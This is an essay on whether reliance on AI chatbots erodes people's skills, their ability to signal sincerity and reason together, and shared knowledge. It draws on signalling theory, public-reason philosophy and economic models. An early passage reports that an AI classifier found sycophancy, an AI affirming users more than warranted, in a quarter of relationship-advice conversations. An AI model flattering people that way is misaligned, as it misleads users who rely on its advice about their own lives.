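# Whether reliance on AI weakens human thinking, shared reasoning and compromise

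## The claims and the terms they use

AI chatbots, of which ChatGPT is the best known, are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. People use them to summarise texts, draft writing and get advice. Critics think relying on chatbots for these tasks may leave people worse at thinking on their own, worse at reasoning with one another, and more alike in what they think.

A woman gets an angry message from her brother, who says she left him to look after their father alone all winter. She pastes it into a chatbot, adds a few lines about how unfair he is being, and asks what to write back. The chatbot writes a calm, well-organized reply, and she changes two words before sending it.

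The first claim is that she may get worse at working out what her brother is angry about, and how much of it she ought to admit, if she skips that effort every time, as she did here. She may then have nothing to say when he rings instead of writing. The second claim is that the two may find it harder to settle who does what next winter, because her brother cannot tell from her reply whether she thought about his winter at all. The reply may well be kinder than anything she would have written in a temper, but it lacks what some theorists call a mental proof, an observable act that credibly shows something about a person's mind. The third claim is that many people with an angry sibling may send much the same letter, because they put much the same request to the same few systems, and may in time come to share one idea of what a decent apology is.

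Each of these claims can be true even if the others are false. The woman might keep all her skill and still mislead her brother about how sorry she is. Everyone in a country could send identical apologies while remaining able to write different ones. A study that finds weaker exam results after chatbot use is therefore weak evidence about whether siblings make up.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives some idea of how common such requests are. The company, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and 12% of those conversations concerned relationships, or about seven in every thousand overall. An automated classifier found sycophancy, a tendency to affirm the user more than is warranted, in 25%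 of the relationship conversations, against 9% of all the guidance conversations. This matters for the brother because the chatbot has only his sister's account of him. However, the classifier was itself a Claude model, and the transcripts don't record what anyone did afterwards. The rate also varies between models. In a stress test on relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor.

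### Skills, common ground and variety

Psychologists would call what the woman did cognitive offloading, which means shifting part of a mental task onto an outside aid. Using a shopping list or a satnav is offloading too. The term doesn't imply harm. People offload because thinking is tiring and memory is unreliable, and they are mostly better off for it.

Any harm from relying on AI comes through reduced practice. Deskilling is the partial loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a bookkeeper who used to add columns in her head now struggles to add up a restaurant bill after ten years of using spreadsheets. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it, as when a trainee programmer has used AI to generate every program since his first week and cannot find a fault in one by hand. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing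 the same person before and after a period of relying on a tool, but they can detect never-skilling only by comparing people who learned with AI to people who learned the trade another way.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. The woman over-relies if the chatbot's letter puts their father's operation in the wrong month and she sends it anyway because it reads smoothly. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Some writers use "over-reliance" more loosely. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) uses it for excessive dependence of any kind. The narrower definition lets researchers count cases, provided the task has a right answer. It also covers the results of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. By this definition, a person who hands everything to a system that never errs cannot over-rely on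 it, yet gets no practice. As AI systems become more accurate, over-reliance may well decline while deskilling gets worse.

Shared reasoning is at risk between the siblings. It consists of the practice of giving, weighing and answering reasons with others, and the premises that make this possible. Those premises are the siblings' common ground, the propositions that both accept for the purposes of the conversation and know each other to accept. Both accept that their father could not be left alone overnight, and each knows the other accepts it, so neither argues the point. They can accept a proposition without believing it. The sister may grant that last winter was exceptionally hard to keep the conversation moving, while privately doubting it.

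A compromise is a settlement in which parties who still disagree each give something up. For example, she accepts every second weekend and he drops his demand for money, though each still thinks the other behaved badly. If they had come to agree about what they were arguing about, that would be consensus, which is often harder to reach. People can compromise without changing their minds, but they will find it difficult unless they know what the other side cannot give up, and they usually learn that by arguing.

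Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of ideas, wording or beliefs across a group, whether or not the quality of each item changes. A thousand AI-drafted apologies might each be better than what the sender would have written, yet be nearly identical to one another. Reading one apology would not reveal this, so researchers have to collect many texts and measure how much they differ. Some economists also model knowledge collapse, a decline in shared human knowledge caused by reliance on AI.

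### Performance with AI, unaided performance and lasting capacity

Much public argument about AI and thinking fails to distinguish three quantities. Performance with AI is how well a person does a task using the system. Unaided performance is how well the same person does it once the AI is gone. Lasting capacity is what the person could still do, or quickly relearn, given time, a reason to try and a little practice. A firm that reports its staff write faster with a chatbot has measured performance with AI. An exam without devices measures unaided performance. Headlines about AI making people stupid are usually about lasting capacity, which is the hardest of the three to observe.

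A fall in unaided performance need not mean a fall in capacity. People may just be out of practice. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's 1992 theory of forgetting separates how well a person has learned something from how easily they can recall it at the moment. On their account, disuse makes recall harder but leaves the learning in place, so someone who has not spoken French for ten years does badly on the first day in Lyon and much better by the end of the week. A student who has just spent an hour with a helpful chatbot may also not try very hard once it is taken away. People also choose what to memorise, and they have less reason to memorise a fact they expect to look up again.

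In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, which people learn through practice, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention, which underlie all skills. They expect complete offloading to hinder or erode skills, but they are much less sure that it would weaken basic abilities. Their doubt rests on years of brain training research, in which drilling people on memory and attention tasks has mostly improved performance on those tasks and little else. Since deliberate exercise barely improves basic abilities, a lack of exercise may not weaken them much.

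This inference is reasonable but indirect. Cash and colleagues themselves note that schooling is an exception, since it does seem to produce modest changes in basic abilities. Most brain-training programmes neither last for years nor take place in childhood, as schooling does. Growing up with a chatbot looks more like schooling in these respects, but nobody yet has data on its effects.

A single test given soon after people stop using AI cannot distinguish a real loss of ability from lack of practice or low effort. To do so, researchers would have to test again after a delay, give everyone a short refresher and see who recovers, or set a different task that draws on the same underlying ability.

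Even a permanent loss of skill may not matter. Few people can now extract a square root on paper, and few are worse off for it. A lost skill matters when somebody still needs it because the aid fails, is not allowed or cannot be brought along, and when another skill depends on it. Mental arithmetic is an example of the second situation. Hardly anyone needs it for its own sake, but a person with no feel for numbers will not notice that a typing slip has multiplied a bill by ten. Both situations apply to the woman. She will sooner or later have to talk to her brother face to face, and she needs to be able to see what he is upset about to spot a bad reply from the chatbot.

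### Writing, calculators and search engines

Such worries are old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who rejects the gift of writing because he thinks people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. Pocket calculators raised the same fear in schools. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine), where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back in basic arithmetic. French (2025), in *Is ChatGPT making us stupid?*, recalls Nicholas Carr's 2008 essay in *The Atlantic*, which argued that search engines were weakening people's ability to think deeply and retain knowledge. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner found that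 people remembered trivia less well when they expected a computer to keep it for them. A replication project in 2018 failed to reproduce one experiment from that paper, on whether hard questions make people think of computers, but the memory effect has held up better. Cash and colleagues consider the evidence for it considerable, and attribute the effect partly to people putting less effort into learning what they can store elsewhere.

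In both cases, the measured loss was mostly limited to what people had handed over. Defenders of AI find this encouraging. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed that a mind includes the tools it thinks with. On this view, a notebook or a tally of notches on bone can be part of someone's thinking rather than a threat to it. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, accept that earlier aids often led people to reorganise their mental work without decline. But they doubt that the pattern will simply repeat, because AI also explains, weighs evidence and recommends.

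That doubt seems well placed. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to divide by what, and the pupils in the calculator studies went on making those decisions. TIME (2026) points out in an article on offloading that notebooks took over memory and maps took over navigation, whereas AI can also take over analysis, ideas and decisions. The precedents show that offloading as such does little general harm, but they provide much less evidence about offloading the part of the task that earlier tools left to the user.

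### How many people use AI, and for what

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News. By December its maker, OpenAI, was reporting more than 1.2 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Use varies widely between countries. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), put it above half the population in some countries and probably below a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. However, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows the fastest relative growth in less developed countries. The same data show that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

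Surveys avoid the problem of duplicate accounts. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About a quarter used chatbots every day, another quarter used them less often, and half did not use them at all. Around four in ten used them to look for information, 38% of those with jobs used them for work, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries above search results, so more people read AI-written text than say they use a chatbot.

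OpenAI sorted ChatGPT messages in 2025 into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%). "Doing" means having ChatGPT produce something, such as a draft or code, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found it more than twice as common at work as outside it. The share of "doing" messages doesn't measure how much use threatens skills, because people can also skip practice by asking. A student who asks for the solution to a problem and a student who asks why her own solution failed both count as asking, but only the first has skipped the practice.

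### Control groups, effect sizes and confidence intervals

Most research on these questions comes from outside AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, none on deskilling. Psychologists, economists, doctors and education researchers have done more, and they report their results in the same statistical terms.

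Suppose researchers want to know whether practising algebra with a chatbot leaves students worse at algebra. They have 50 students practise with the chatbot and 50 without it, then test all 100 with no help. The 50 who practised without it are the control group, and their scores are used to estimate how the others would have done without the chatbot. The comparison is fair only if the groups were alike to begin with, which is why researchers assign students at random. If students choose for themselves, those who pick the chatbot may already have been struggling. The result can also depend on whether the control group practises with, for example, a textbook or a search engine.

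Say the control group averages 70 points on the test and the chatbot group 65. Whether five points is a lot depends on how much students differ anyway. Cohen's $d$, the most common effect size, divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{chatbot}}}{s}$$

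Here $s$ is the standard deviation pooled across both groups. If $s$ is 10 points, then $d$ is 0.5, and the average student in the chatbot group scores below about 69% of the control group. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because $d$ has no units, researchers can use it to compare results from tests with different scales, such as an algebra test and a memory test. The sign of $d$ depends only on which average comes first in the subtraction.

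A different 100 students would have given a slightly different result, and a confidence interval shows how different it might plausibly have been. The 95% interval around the five-point gap runs from about 1 to 9 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true gap. With 500 students in each group, the interval would shrink to roughly 3.8 to 6.2 points. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but they do not establish that there is none. In a small study, the data may be equally compatible with a large effect.

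## Why cooperation may depend on people doing their own reasoning

Two siblings deciding who will look after their father next winter each need some idea of what the other wants and some reason to believe the other will keep a promise. Critics give three arguments that people lose this understanding and trust when AI does their reasoning for them. The first is about what people can infer about a sender from a message, the second is about the exchange of reasons, and the third is about institutions, such as courts and universities, in which strangers cooperate under shared rules.

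### What an apology proves

Anyone who wants forgiveness will say they are sorry, so the words alone give the injured person little reason to believe them. Reputation, social norms and the threat of punishment keep people honest in many settings, but they are less effective among strangers, and an apology has to convince someone who has just been given a reason for distrust. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) argue in *Undermining Mental Proof* that people in these situations rely on mental proofs, which work through costly signalling, proof of knowledge, or both.

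The economist Michael Spence described costly signalling in 1973 to explain why people take degrees in subjects they will never use. If able people find studying easier, only they will think a degree worth the trouble, and an employer can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful. Biologists use the same idea to explain why gazelles leap in front of wild dogs, since a slow gazelle needs that energy to escape. Such a signal is credible only if those who fake it would lose more than they gain.

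Suppose forgiveness is worth 6 to anyone who has hurt a friend. A good apology costs a sincere person 2 in effort, because she has been going over the matter anyway. It costs an insincere person 8, because he has to work out what he did wrong and put up with the discomfort. She gains 4 by apologising. He would lose 2, so he doesn't bother, and the friend can take any good apology as sincere. In general an apology separates the two when

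$$c_{\text{sincere}} < B < c_{\text{insincere}}$$

where $B$ is the value of forgiveness and each $c$ is the cost of apologising. With costs of 2 and 8, that holds for any $B$ between 2 and 8.

If a chatbot reduces the effort of writing the letter to 1 for both sincere and insincere offenders, each gains 5 by apologising. Both therefore apologise, and the reader learns nothing about who is sincere. If half of all offenders are sincere, the chance that this one is sincere is still one half after reading the letter. A reader who understands this will stop forgiving people because of a letter, and sincere offenders will lose a way of showing that they mean it.

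If AI instead halves the effort of apologizing, to 1 for the sincere person and 4 for the insincere one, both will apologize when forgiveness is worth 6. An apology then distinguishes them only when forgiveness is worth between 1 and 4, as it might be after a forgotten birthday but not after an affair. The friend could bring the effort back to 2 and 8 by asking for a letter twice as long and detailed, if that takes twice the work. This doesn't help if AI has made apologizing equally easy for both people, because even ten letters would take them the same effort.

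A signal can also work when it takes the same time or effort from everyone, provided people stand to gain different amounts from sending it. Driving across the country to apologise would take up anyone's Saturday, but only someone who wants the friendship to last will do it.

In a proof of knowledge, an idea from cryptography, a prover convinces a verifier that she knows something by doing what she could hardly do without knowing it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues set out two conditions in 1985: an honest prover can always convince the verifier, and a dishonest one almost never can. An oral exam is a rough everyday version. The examiner asks a few questions that the candidate could not foresee and, if she answers well, infers that she knows the rest.

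Wojtowicz and DeDeo adopt the psychiatrist Aaron Lazare's view that a good apology names who hurt whom, describes what happened in detail, recognises the harm and admits that it broke a norm. A sister who writes "I'm sorry you were alone the night Dad fell, and that I didn't ring until Thursday" shows that she knows what went wrong. But if her brother's angry message mentioned both details, a chatbot can write the same sentence even if she has understood neither. On this account an apology must show both understanding and effort, because it fails if it takes great effort but addresses the wrong thing, or if it is accurate but looks offhand.

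### Whether cheap writing removes the proof

This argument counts most heavily against relying on AI if AI evens out the effort people have to make, rather than just reducing it. The best evidence on this comes from hiring. In April 2023 the online labour market Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that writes a tailored cover letter at one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the tool improved tailoring most for workers whose earlier letters had been least tailored, which narrowed the gap between them and other workers. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer then fell by 52%, starting in the first month. It also fell for letters written without the tool, although some of those writers may have used ChatGPT. Employers could not tell which letters had been written with the tool, so people who still did the work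 themselves got less credit for it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same platform. Before chatbots, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted who would complete the job, so employers had good reason to value it. After chatbots arrived, tailoring no longer predicted completion. Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and simulated it without signalling. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

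These are large shifts in who gets work, but cooperation did not collapse in either study. In the simulation, the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, and employers gained very slightly because wages dropped. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the months after the launch. Losing a mental proof may therefore redistribute the gains from cooperation more than it reduces them, at least in a market where a platform enforces payment and keeps reviews, protections that a brother deciding whether to forgive does not have.

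The argument also assumes that readers realise when AI has written a message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to judge the senders of emails in imagined situations. Participants who were told nothing about AI judged senders about as kindly as those who knew that the sender had written every word. They showed no suspicion, although 46% of all participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Only those who knew for certain that AI had written the email judged the sender harshly. Experiments with AI-written apologies usually find the same result.

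This is a real objection to the prediction that trust will break down soon, but it does not make a letter proof of sincerity again. If nobody suspects anything, insincere people receive forgiveness that readers meant for sincere ones. Readers may also learn to doubt letters at different speeds. An average job on Freelancer.com drew about 51 bids, and employers found out afterwards who could do the work. Experienced employers discounted tailored letters the most. The brother, by contrast, gets one letter and may have to wait until next winter to learn whether his sister meant it.

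Wojtowicz and DeDeo concede, following Spence, that signalling can be wasteful and that people may sometimes be better off without it. If the friend in the example would have forgiven anyone, the effort was wasted. Some sincere people also write with difficulty, or in a second language, and for them a good apology may always have required an effort of 8. A chatbot lets them say what they mean. The people most at risk from losing the signal are those with no other way to establish themselves, such as a student in a country without trustworthy qualifications who writes to a foreign professor. A thoughtful email used to show that student's ability and motivation, whereas a student from a famous university can manage without one.

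Mental proofs can also be added together. When a hundred residents each spend an evening writing to the council, councillors learn how many people care as well as what they think. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received millions of automated comments during its rule-making on net neutrality. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* that this was mainly a nuisance if the regulator wanted only arguments and information. If it also wanted evidence that citizens cared enough to take part, the automated comments destroyed that evidence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect that once everybody knows how easy it is to fake a crowd, people will start to discount real ones.

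### Arguments and the people who hold them

This problem does not seem to apply to arguments. If an argument's premises are true and its steps are sound, it should not matter who wrote it or how long it took to write.

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), propose that the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments in communication. People depend heavily on what others tell them, and others may deceive them. Listeners can rarely tell from a statement alone whether it is honest, so they practise what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. They judge whether the speaker is competent and well disposed, and they check the message against what they already believe. A speaker whom the listener does not trust can still start from premises the listener accepts and show that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. On this view,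 arguments are most useful where trust is lacking, because listeners can check each step themselves and depend less on the speaker's sincerity.

The theory gives more cause for concern when people reason without opponents. Mercier and Sperber argue that people mostly look for reasons supporting what they already think. This does little harm when two people disagree and each has to answer the other's case, but more when a person reasons alone. A sister who asks an agreeable chatbot why her brother is being unfair is close to reasoning alone, except that her case comes back better written. Mercier and Sperber (2019) add that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. If so, people may turn to AI to handle their disagreements more readily than they should.

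In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, the psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011) accepts that reasoning may have begun as argument, but holds that humans then adapted it to private reflection and to decisions with serious consequences. If he is right, people can catch some of their own mistakes without an opponent, so the loss of human argument matters somewhat less, but a person who stops reasoning loses more than skill in debate.

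The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes the idea that the rules governing common life must be justifiable to everyone they are meant to bind. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, John Rawls says officials and candidates have a duty of civility to explain to citizens why they support fundamental political positions, using the conception of justice they think most reasonable. He also wants them to act from those reasons. A minister who sends out a chatbot's defence of her policy has explained it, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones she acted on.

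Michael Neblo's *Motive Matters* gives the example of a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people, but who can cite respectable arguments against the policy. He can offer good reasons for his position, but they are not why he holds it. Such people have always been able to borrow arguments, and AI now lets them do so with very little effort, for any position and any motive.

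This matters for compromise because people try to address the reasons they hear. Suppose the sister's letter says she can't take weekends because of work, and her brother offers to pay for a carer on the weekends she is working. If work is the obstacle, his offer solves the problem. But the chatbot may have given work as the reason because it was the most presentable one, when she actually dreads sleeping in that house. In that case the offer doesn't help, and her brother concludes that nothing will satisfy her.

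Common ground can fail in a similar way. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treated an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, which takes effect unless somebody objects. The sister's letter grants that her brother did most of the nights. He thanks her and starts to plan on that basis. If she never read the sentence closely, she will dispute it when they meet, and he will think she has gone back on her word. Stalnaker called a conversation defective when the participants take different things for granted, as the siblings do here without knowing it.

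### When neither side produced its reasons

Both siblings might use chatbots throughout but read each draft, cut what they do not believe and be ready to defend the rest. The usual presumption would then still apply, since each holds the reasons given and would give way to better ones. Neither Rawls nor Stalnaker requires people to have thought of their reasons themselves, and most people got their political arguments from somebody else. At the other extreme, both siblings might forward the letters unread. The whole exchange would then be written by two programs, and refuting a reason in it would change nobody's mind.

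Most people will probably do something in between, skimming the draft and finding it reasonable. Neither sibling can then tell from the other's arguments which demands matter most. People used to argue longest for what they were least willing to give up, but a chatbot will argue equally well for all five of one sibling's demands, including the two she would drop tomorrow. American courts face a similar problem when they require government agencies to give detailed reasons for new rules. As Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour explain, one theory is that drafting the reasons forces an agency to deliberate, and another is that the work involved shows the court how much the agency values the rule. AI drafting could undermine the requirement on either theory.

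Mercier and Sperber argue that people often find reasons for their conclusions only after reaching them, so it was arguably always generous to presume that the reasons people give are the ones that persuaded them. Still, someone who makes up a reason during an argument hears herself give it and has to keep what she says next consistent with it. Someone who can't remember what her AI-assisted letter said is under less pressure to stay consistent with it.

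People may also stop listening to arguments altogether. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that if AI can argue better than any human for any view, people may become more stubborn and more sceptical of every argument they meet. This would repeat the apology example on a larger scale. When a persuasive case is equally easy to make whether or not its conclusion is true, listeners learn little from its persuasiveness. Those who can check the steps can still judge the argument, so the loss of unaided skill would make this problem worse.

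### Institutions

Most cooperation is between strangers, who rely on institutions. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and expectations of a field such as medicine, law or journalism. Someone who loses a court case usually accepts the result, partly because the judge heard both sides, gave reasons and can be overruled on appeal.

Hartzog and Silbey, both law professors, argue that institutions keep this kind of acceptance only while their members have expertise, make decisions that others can contest, and deal with one another enough to disagree in good faith. They think AI damages all three, even when people use it as its makers intend. Staff who leave judgements to AI get less practice at making them and stop passing on know-how to their successors. When a program rejects an insurance claim, the patient sees that her bill has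 gone up but doesn't know what rule the program applied or whom to argue with. Colleagues who consult a flattering assistant instead of each other lose the habit of working through disagreements.

They also argue that a machine cannot take a stand, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not report it as a real attack. Whistleblowers risk their jobs, which gives others a reason to take them seriously. This is another example of costly signalling, and an AI system that objects to a decision has no livelihood to risk. *Cooperation After the Algorithm* (Codreanu, 2026) makes the related point that these systems do not suffer for their mistakes. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed material that a chatbot had made up, and the court could sanction only the humans involved.

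Hartzog and Silbey's premises don't justify calling AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions. They argue that an institution loses whether AI is right or wrong, because staff lose skill and standing when it is right and someone has to repair the damage when it is wrong. Much the same argument would apply to a good medical reference book, which spares doctors some memorising and occasionally misleads them, yet hospitals are better for having it. Whether AI does net harm depends on how large the losses are compared with the gains, and the evidence they cite is mostly about individual workers. In one survey, for example, 42% of people who had received sloppy AI-generated work from a colleague saw that colleague as less trustworthy afterwards. This is a plausible first step towards institutional decay, but it doesn't show that a court or a university would lose its legitimacy.

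One of their premises, that AI systems can recombine existing ideas but rarely produce original ones, now looks doubtful. In 2026, the announcement of an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, intensified a debate about what mathematical research is for. The reaction, which Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour describe, suggests that the worry about expertise would remain even if AI did produce original ideas. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed a statement saying that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. They doubted that more solutions would sustain the training and exchange that the search for solutions used to bring.

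The main reply is that AI can be designed and deployed with safeguards. Hartzog and Silbey themselves quote Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who think AI could make bureaucracies more transparent if named humans stay accountable, staff can check whether the system works, and nobody introduces it where it would damage the institution's legitimacy. Codreanu proposes similar measures, including permanent logs, clear routes for challenging an output, and rules that make organisations deploying AI bear more of the loss when it fails. Hartzog and Silbey answer that people under pressure to save money will weaken such safeguards. That prediction depends on incentives, which regulators can change. It looks strongest for institutions that are short of money and answer to people with little power to complain.

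### Lawyers, new proofs and better arguments

People have long relied on lawyers, speechwriters and clever friends, and cooperation has survived. This is good evidence that people can cooperate without coming up with every reason themselves. In 2011, while abroad, President Obama had a machine sign a bill into law. The White House relied on a 2005 legal opinion that a president may delegate the signature but not the decision. The same rule would work for most people who draft with AI, who could delegate the wording but still decide for themselves whether they agree with it.

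Human advisers differ from chatbots, though. A lawyer is expensive, so hiring one shows that the client takes the dispute seriously, and the other side usually knows that the lawyer is involved. A lawyer also has to ask what the client will settle for, and can be disciplined for inventing facts. A chatbot may write any given letter as well as a lawyer, but it is cheap, private and available for every quarrel, including the small ones in which people used to practise reasoning for themselves.

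New proofs of effort or ability can replace old ones. On Freelancer.com, the correlation between a worker's reputation score and employers' replies rose by 22% as cover letters lost their value. Universities are returning to oral exams, and at least one publication now takes story pitches only by phone. Some of these proofs are better than the ones they replace, but relying on reputation favours people who already have one, and Cui and colleagues warn that newcomers may lose out.

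Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour argue that writing can be valuable as evidence of something in the writer, because it forms the writer, or because it makes the text what it is. A condolence note can do all three. A replacement for writing may restore only the evidence. An oral exam, for example, shows whether a student understands an argument, but she no longer spends a week constructing and revising one. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions to restore the evidence first, because teachers and employers notice at once when they can't judge people, whereas the loss of practice is slow and affects novices. In the siblings' case, a visit would prove that the sister cares, but she could make it without thinking through his winter.

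The most hopeful reply is that AI can improve people's reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to do so overall, because it can check facts, expose manipulation and talk through a hard question for as long as anyone likes. They also imagine AI delegates that tell each other their clients' secret limits, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. This would solve a problem in bargaining, where each side hides what it would accept and both may miss a settlement. But neither side could explain the compromise, which may matter if one later feels cheated.

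Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilder writing for the Kroc Institute, thinks that current chatbots weaken people's ability to handle conflict, because they offer company but have no needs of their own. But she also lists tools that give students structured practice in discussing controversial topics or let people rehearse a negotiation. She favours a standard under which people on opposing sides agree that an AI system has represented their views fairly, even if they still disagree with each other. A chatbot that met this standard could tell the sister, before she sends her letter, how her brother would respond. Experiments with AI mediators have begun to test whether this kind of help brings people closer together.

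### Pushing premises apart or making them alike

Critics of AI make two seemingly contradictory predictions about shared premises. Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, argues that democratic debate needs citizens to start from the same basic facts, and that personalised AI shows different people different versions of reality. Others expect people's premises to become more alike, because hundreds of millions of people now put their questions to a handful of similar models. Hartzog and Silbey make both claims in one essay, writing that AI output drifts to the middle and that hyper-personalisation hides other people from view.

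The two predicted outcomes would affect cooperation differently. If people's premises diverge, they will find it harder to argue from anything the other side accepts, and compromise should suffer. If their premises converge, compromise should get easier, but people will catch fewer of each other's mistakes, because argument corrects errors only when someone starts from different premises.

Suppose two opponents and two supporters of a new bypass each estimate the percentage by which it would cut town-centre traffic. These invented figures show what a survey might find after some years of AI use.

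| | Opponents | Supporters | Gap between the sides' averages | Gap within each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10, 20 | 30, 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Premises move apart | 0, 20 | 40, 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Premises become alike | 23, 24 | 26, 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Each side becomes uniform | 15, 15 | 35, 35 | 20 | 0 |

The last row shows how both camps of critics could be partly right. Opinions vary less overall, but the sides are as far apart as before, and nobody is left between them to broker a compromise. A study that reported only the total spread of opinion would miss this. None of the rows shows whether the estimates are accurate. If the bypass would cut traffic by only 5%, the residents who agree on about 25% share a false premise and will build the road for a bad reason.

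Researchers could separate the effects of personalisation from those of shared models by putting one question to the same chatbot from accounts with different histories. If personalisation matters, the answers should differ in substance and lean towards what each user already believes. If shared models matter more, the answers should barely vary between accounts, and people who use the same model should come to resemble each other more than they resemble users of a different one. Researchers could also randomly assign people to use a chatbot with its memory of them switched on or off, and ask for their estimates months later. Riva's argument implies that the estimates will move further apart with the memory on. Riva offers a theory but no such measurements. He also groups chatbots with search engines and social media feeds, although they select material for users in quite different ways.

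Whether people seem to become more alike when they use AI may depend on what researchers measure. Two siblings who each describe the winter to the same chatbot may get letters with the same calm tone and three-part structure. A researcher who compared the wording would conclude that the siblings were becoming more alike, but asking each of them who had covered most of the nights might show that they disagreed more than before.

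## Economic models of how AI could deplete shared knowledge

When people argue, they draw on general knowledge, which in economic models means the understanding that a whole community can use. Several researchers have built mathematical models in which AI depletes this knowledge. These models show what would follow if people behaved in a certain way, but none of the models in this section measures whether people actually behave that way.

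The best-known model comes from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), three researchers at MIT. They study agentic AI, which they define as systems that advise a person on their particular circumstances or act on that advice.

### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

Suppose the brother spends several evenings working out why his father keeps falling at night. He finds that his father's falls follow the evening blood-pressure tablet. He also learns how such tablets affect old people in general, which other carers could use. Acemoglu and colleagues call the first context-specific knowledge and the second general knowledge, and they assume that the same effort produces both.

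The brother does the work for his father's sake. If he also posts his findings on a carers' forum, strangers get nearly all the benefit. In the model, each person's contribution to general knowledge is so small that nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work. Economists call such an unrewarded benefit a positive externality, and people tend to produce too little of it even without AI.

Now suppose a chatbot reads the father's list of medicines and suggests asking the doctor about the timing of the dose. The brother gets what he wanted without the evenings of work, and both men are better off. But the brother learns much less about the tablets and doesn't post anything on the forum.

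In the simplest version of the model, each person has to estimate two numbers, one general and one specific to his own situation. He succeeds if both estimates are close enough to the truth. His expected payoff is

$$U = G(X)\,G(Y) - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Here $X$ is the precision of the community's general knowledge, $Y$ is the precision of the person's context-specific knowledge, and $e$ is his effort. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so higher precision means smaller errors. The function $G$ turns a precision into the chance of being close enough, which is 68% for a precision of 1 and 95% for a precision of 4. The exponent $\alpha$, which is always above 1, determines how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome.

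The formula multiplies the two chances, so the two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. A carer gains little from knowing exactly when his father falls if he doesn't know what the tablets do.

Effort and AI advice, by contrast, are substitutes, because both add to $Y$. If someone's context-specific precision is 1, adding one unit through effort raises his chance of being right about his own situation from 68% to 84%. If AI advice has already brought his precision to 4, the same unit raises the chance only from 95% to 97%, so he has much less reason to make the effort.

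### How the stock changes over time

General knowledge goes out of date as new drugs and diseases appear. Acemoglu and colleagues represent this by letting the true value of the general number drift at random from one period to the next. The stock then changes as follows:

$$\frac{1}{X'} = \frac{1}{X + N} + \Sigma^2$$

$X$ is the precision of general knowledge now, and $X'$ is its precision in the next period. $N$ is the public precision that everyone's efforts add, and $\Sigma^2$ is the variance of the drift. The equation switches from precision to variance because new evidence adds to precision, while the drift adds to the variance of the error.

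With a stock of 2 and a drift variance of 0.1, the next stock is about 2.31 if people add new precision of 1. If they add 0.5, it stays at 2.00, because the new knowledge exactly replaces what went out of date. If they add only 0.25, it falls to about 1.84.

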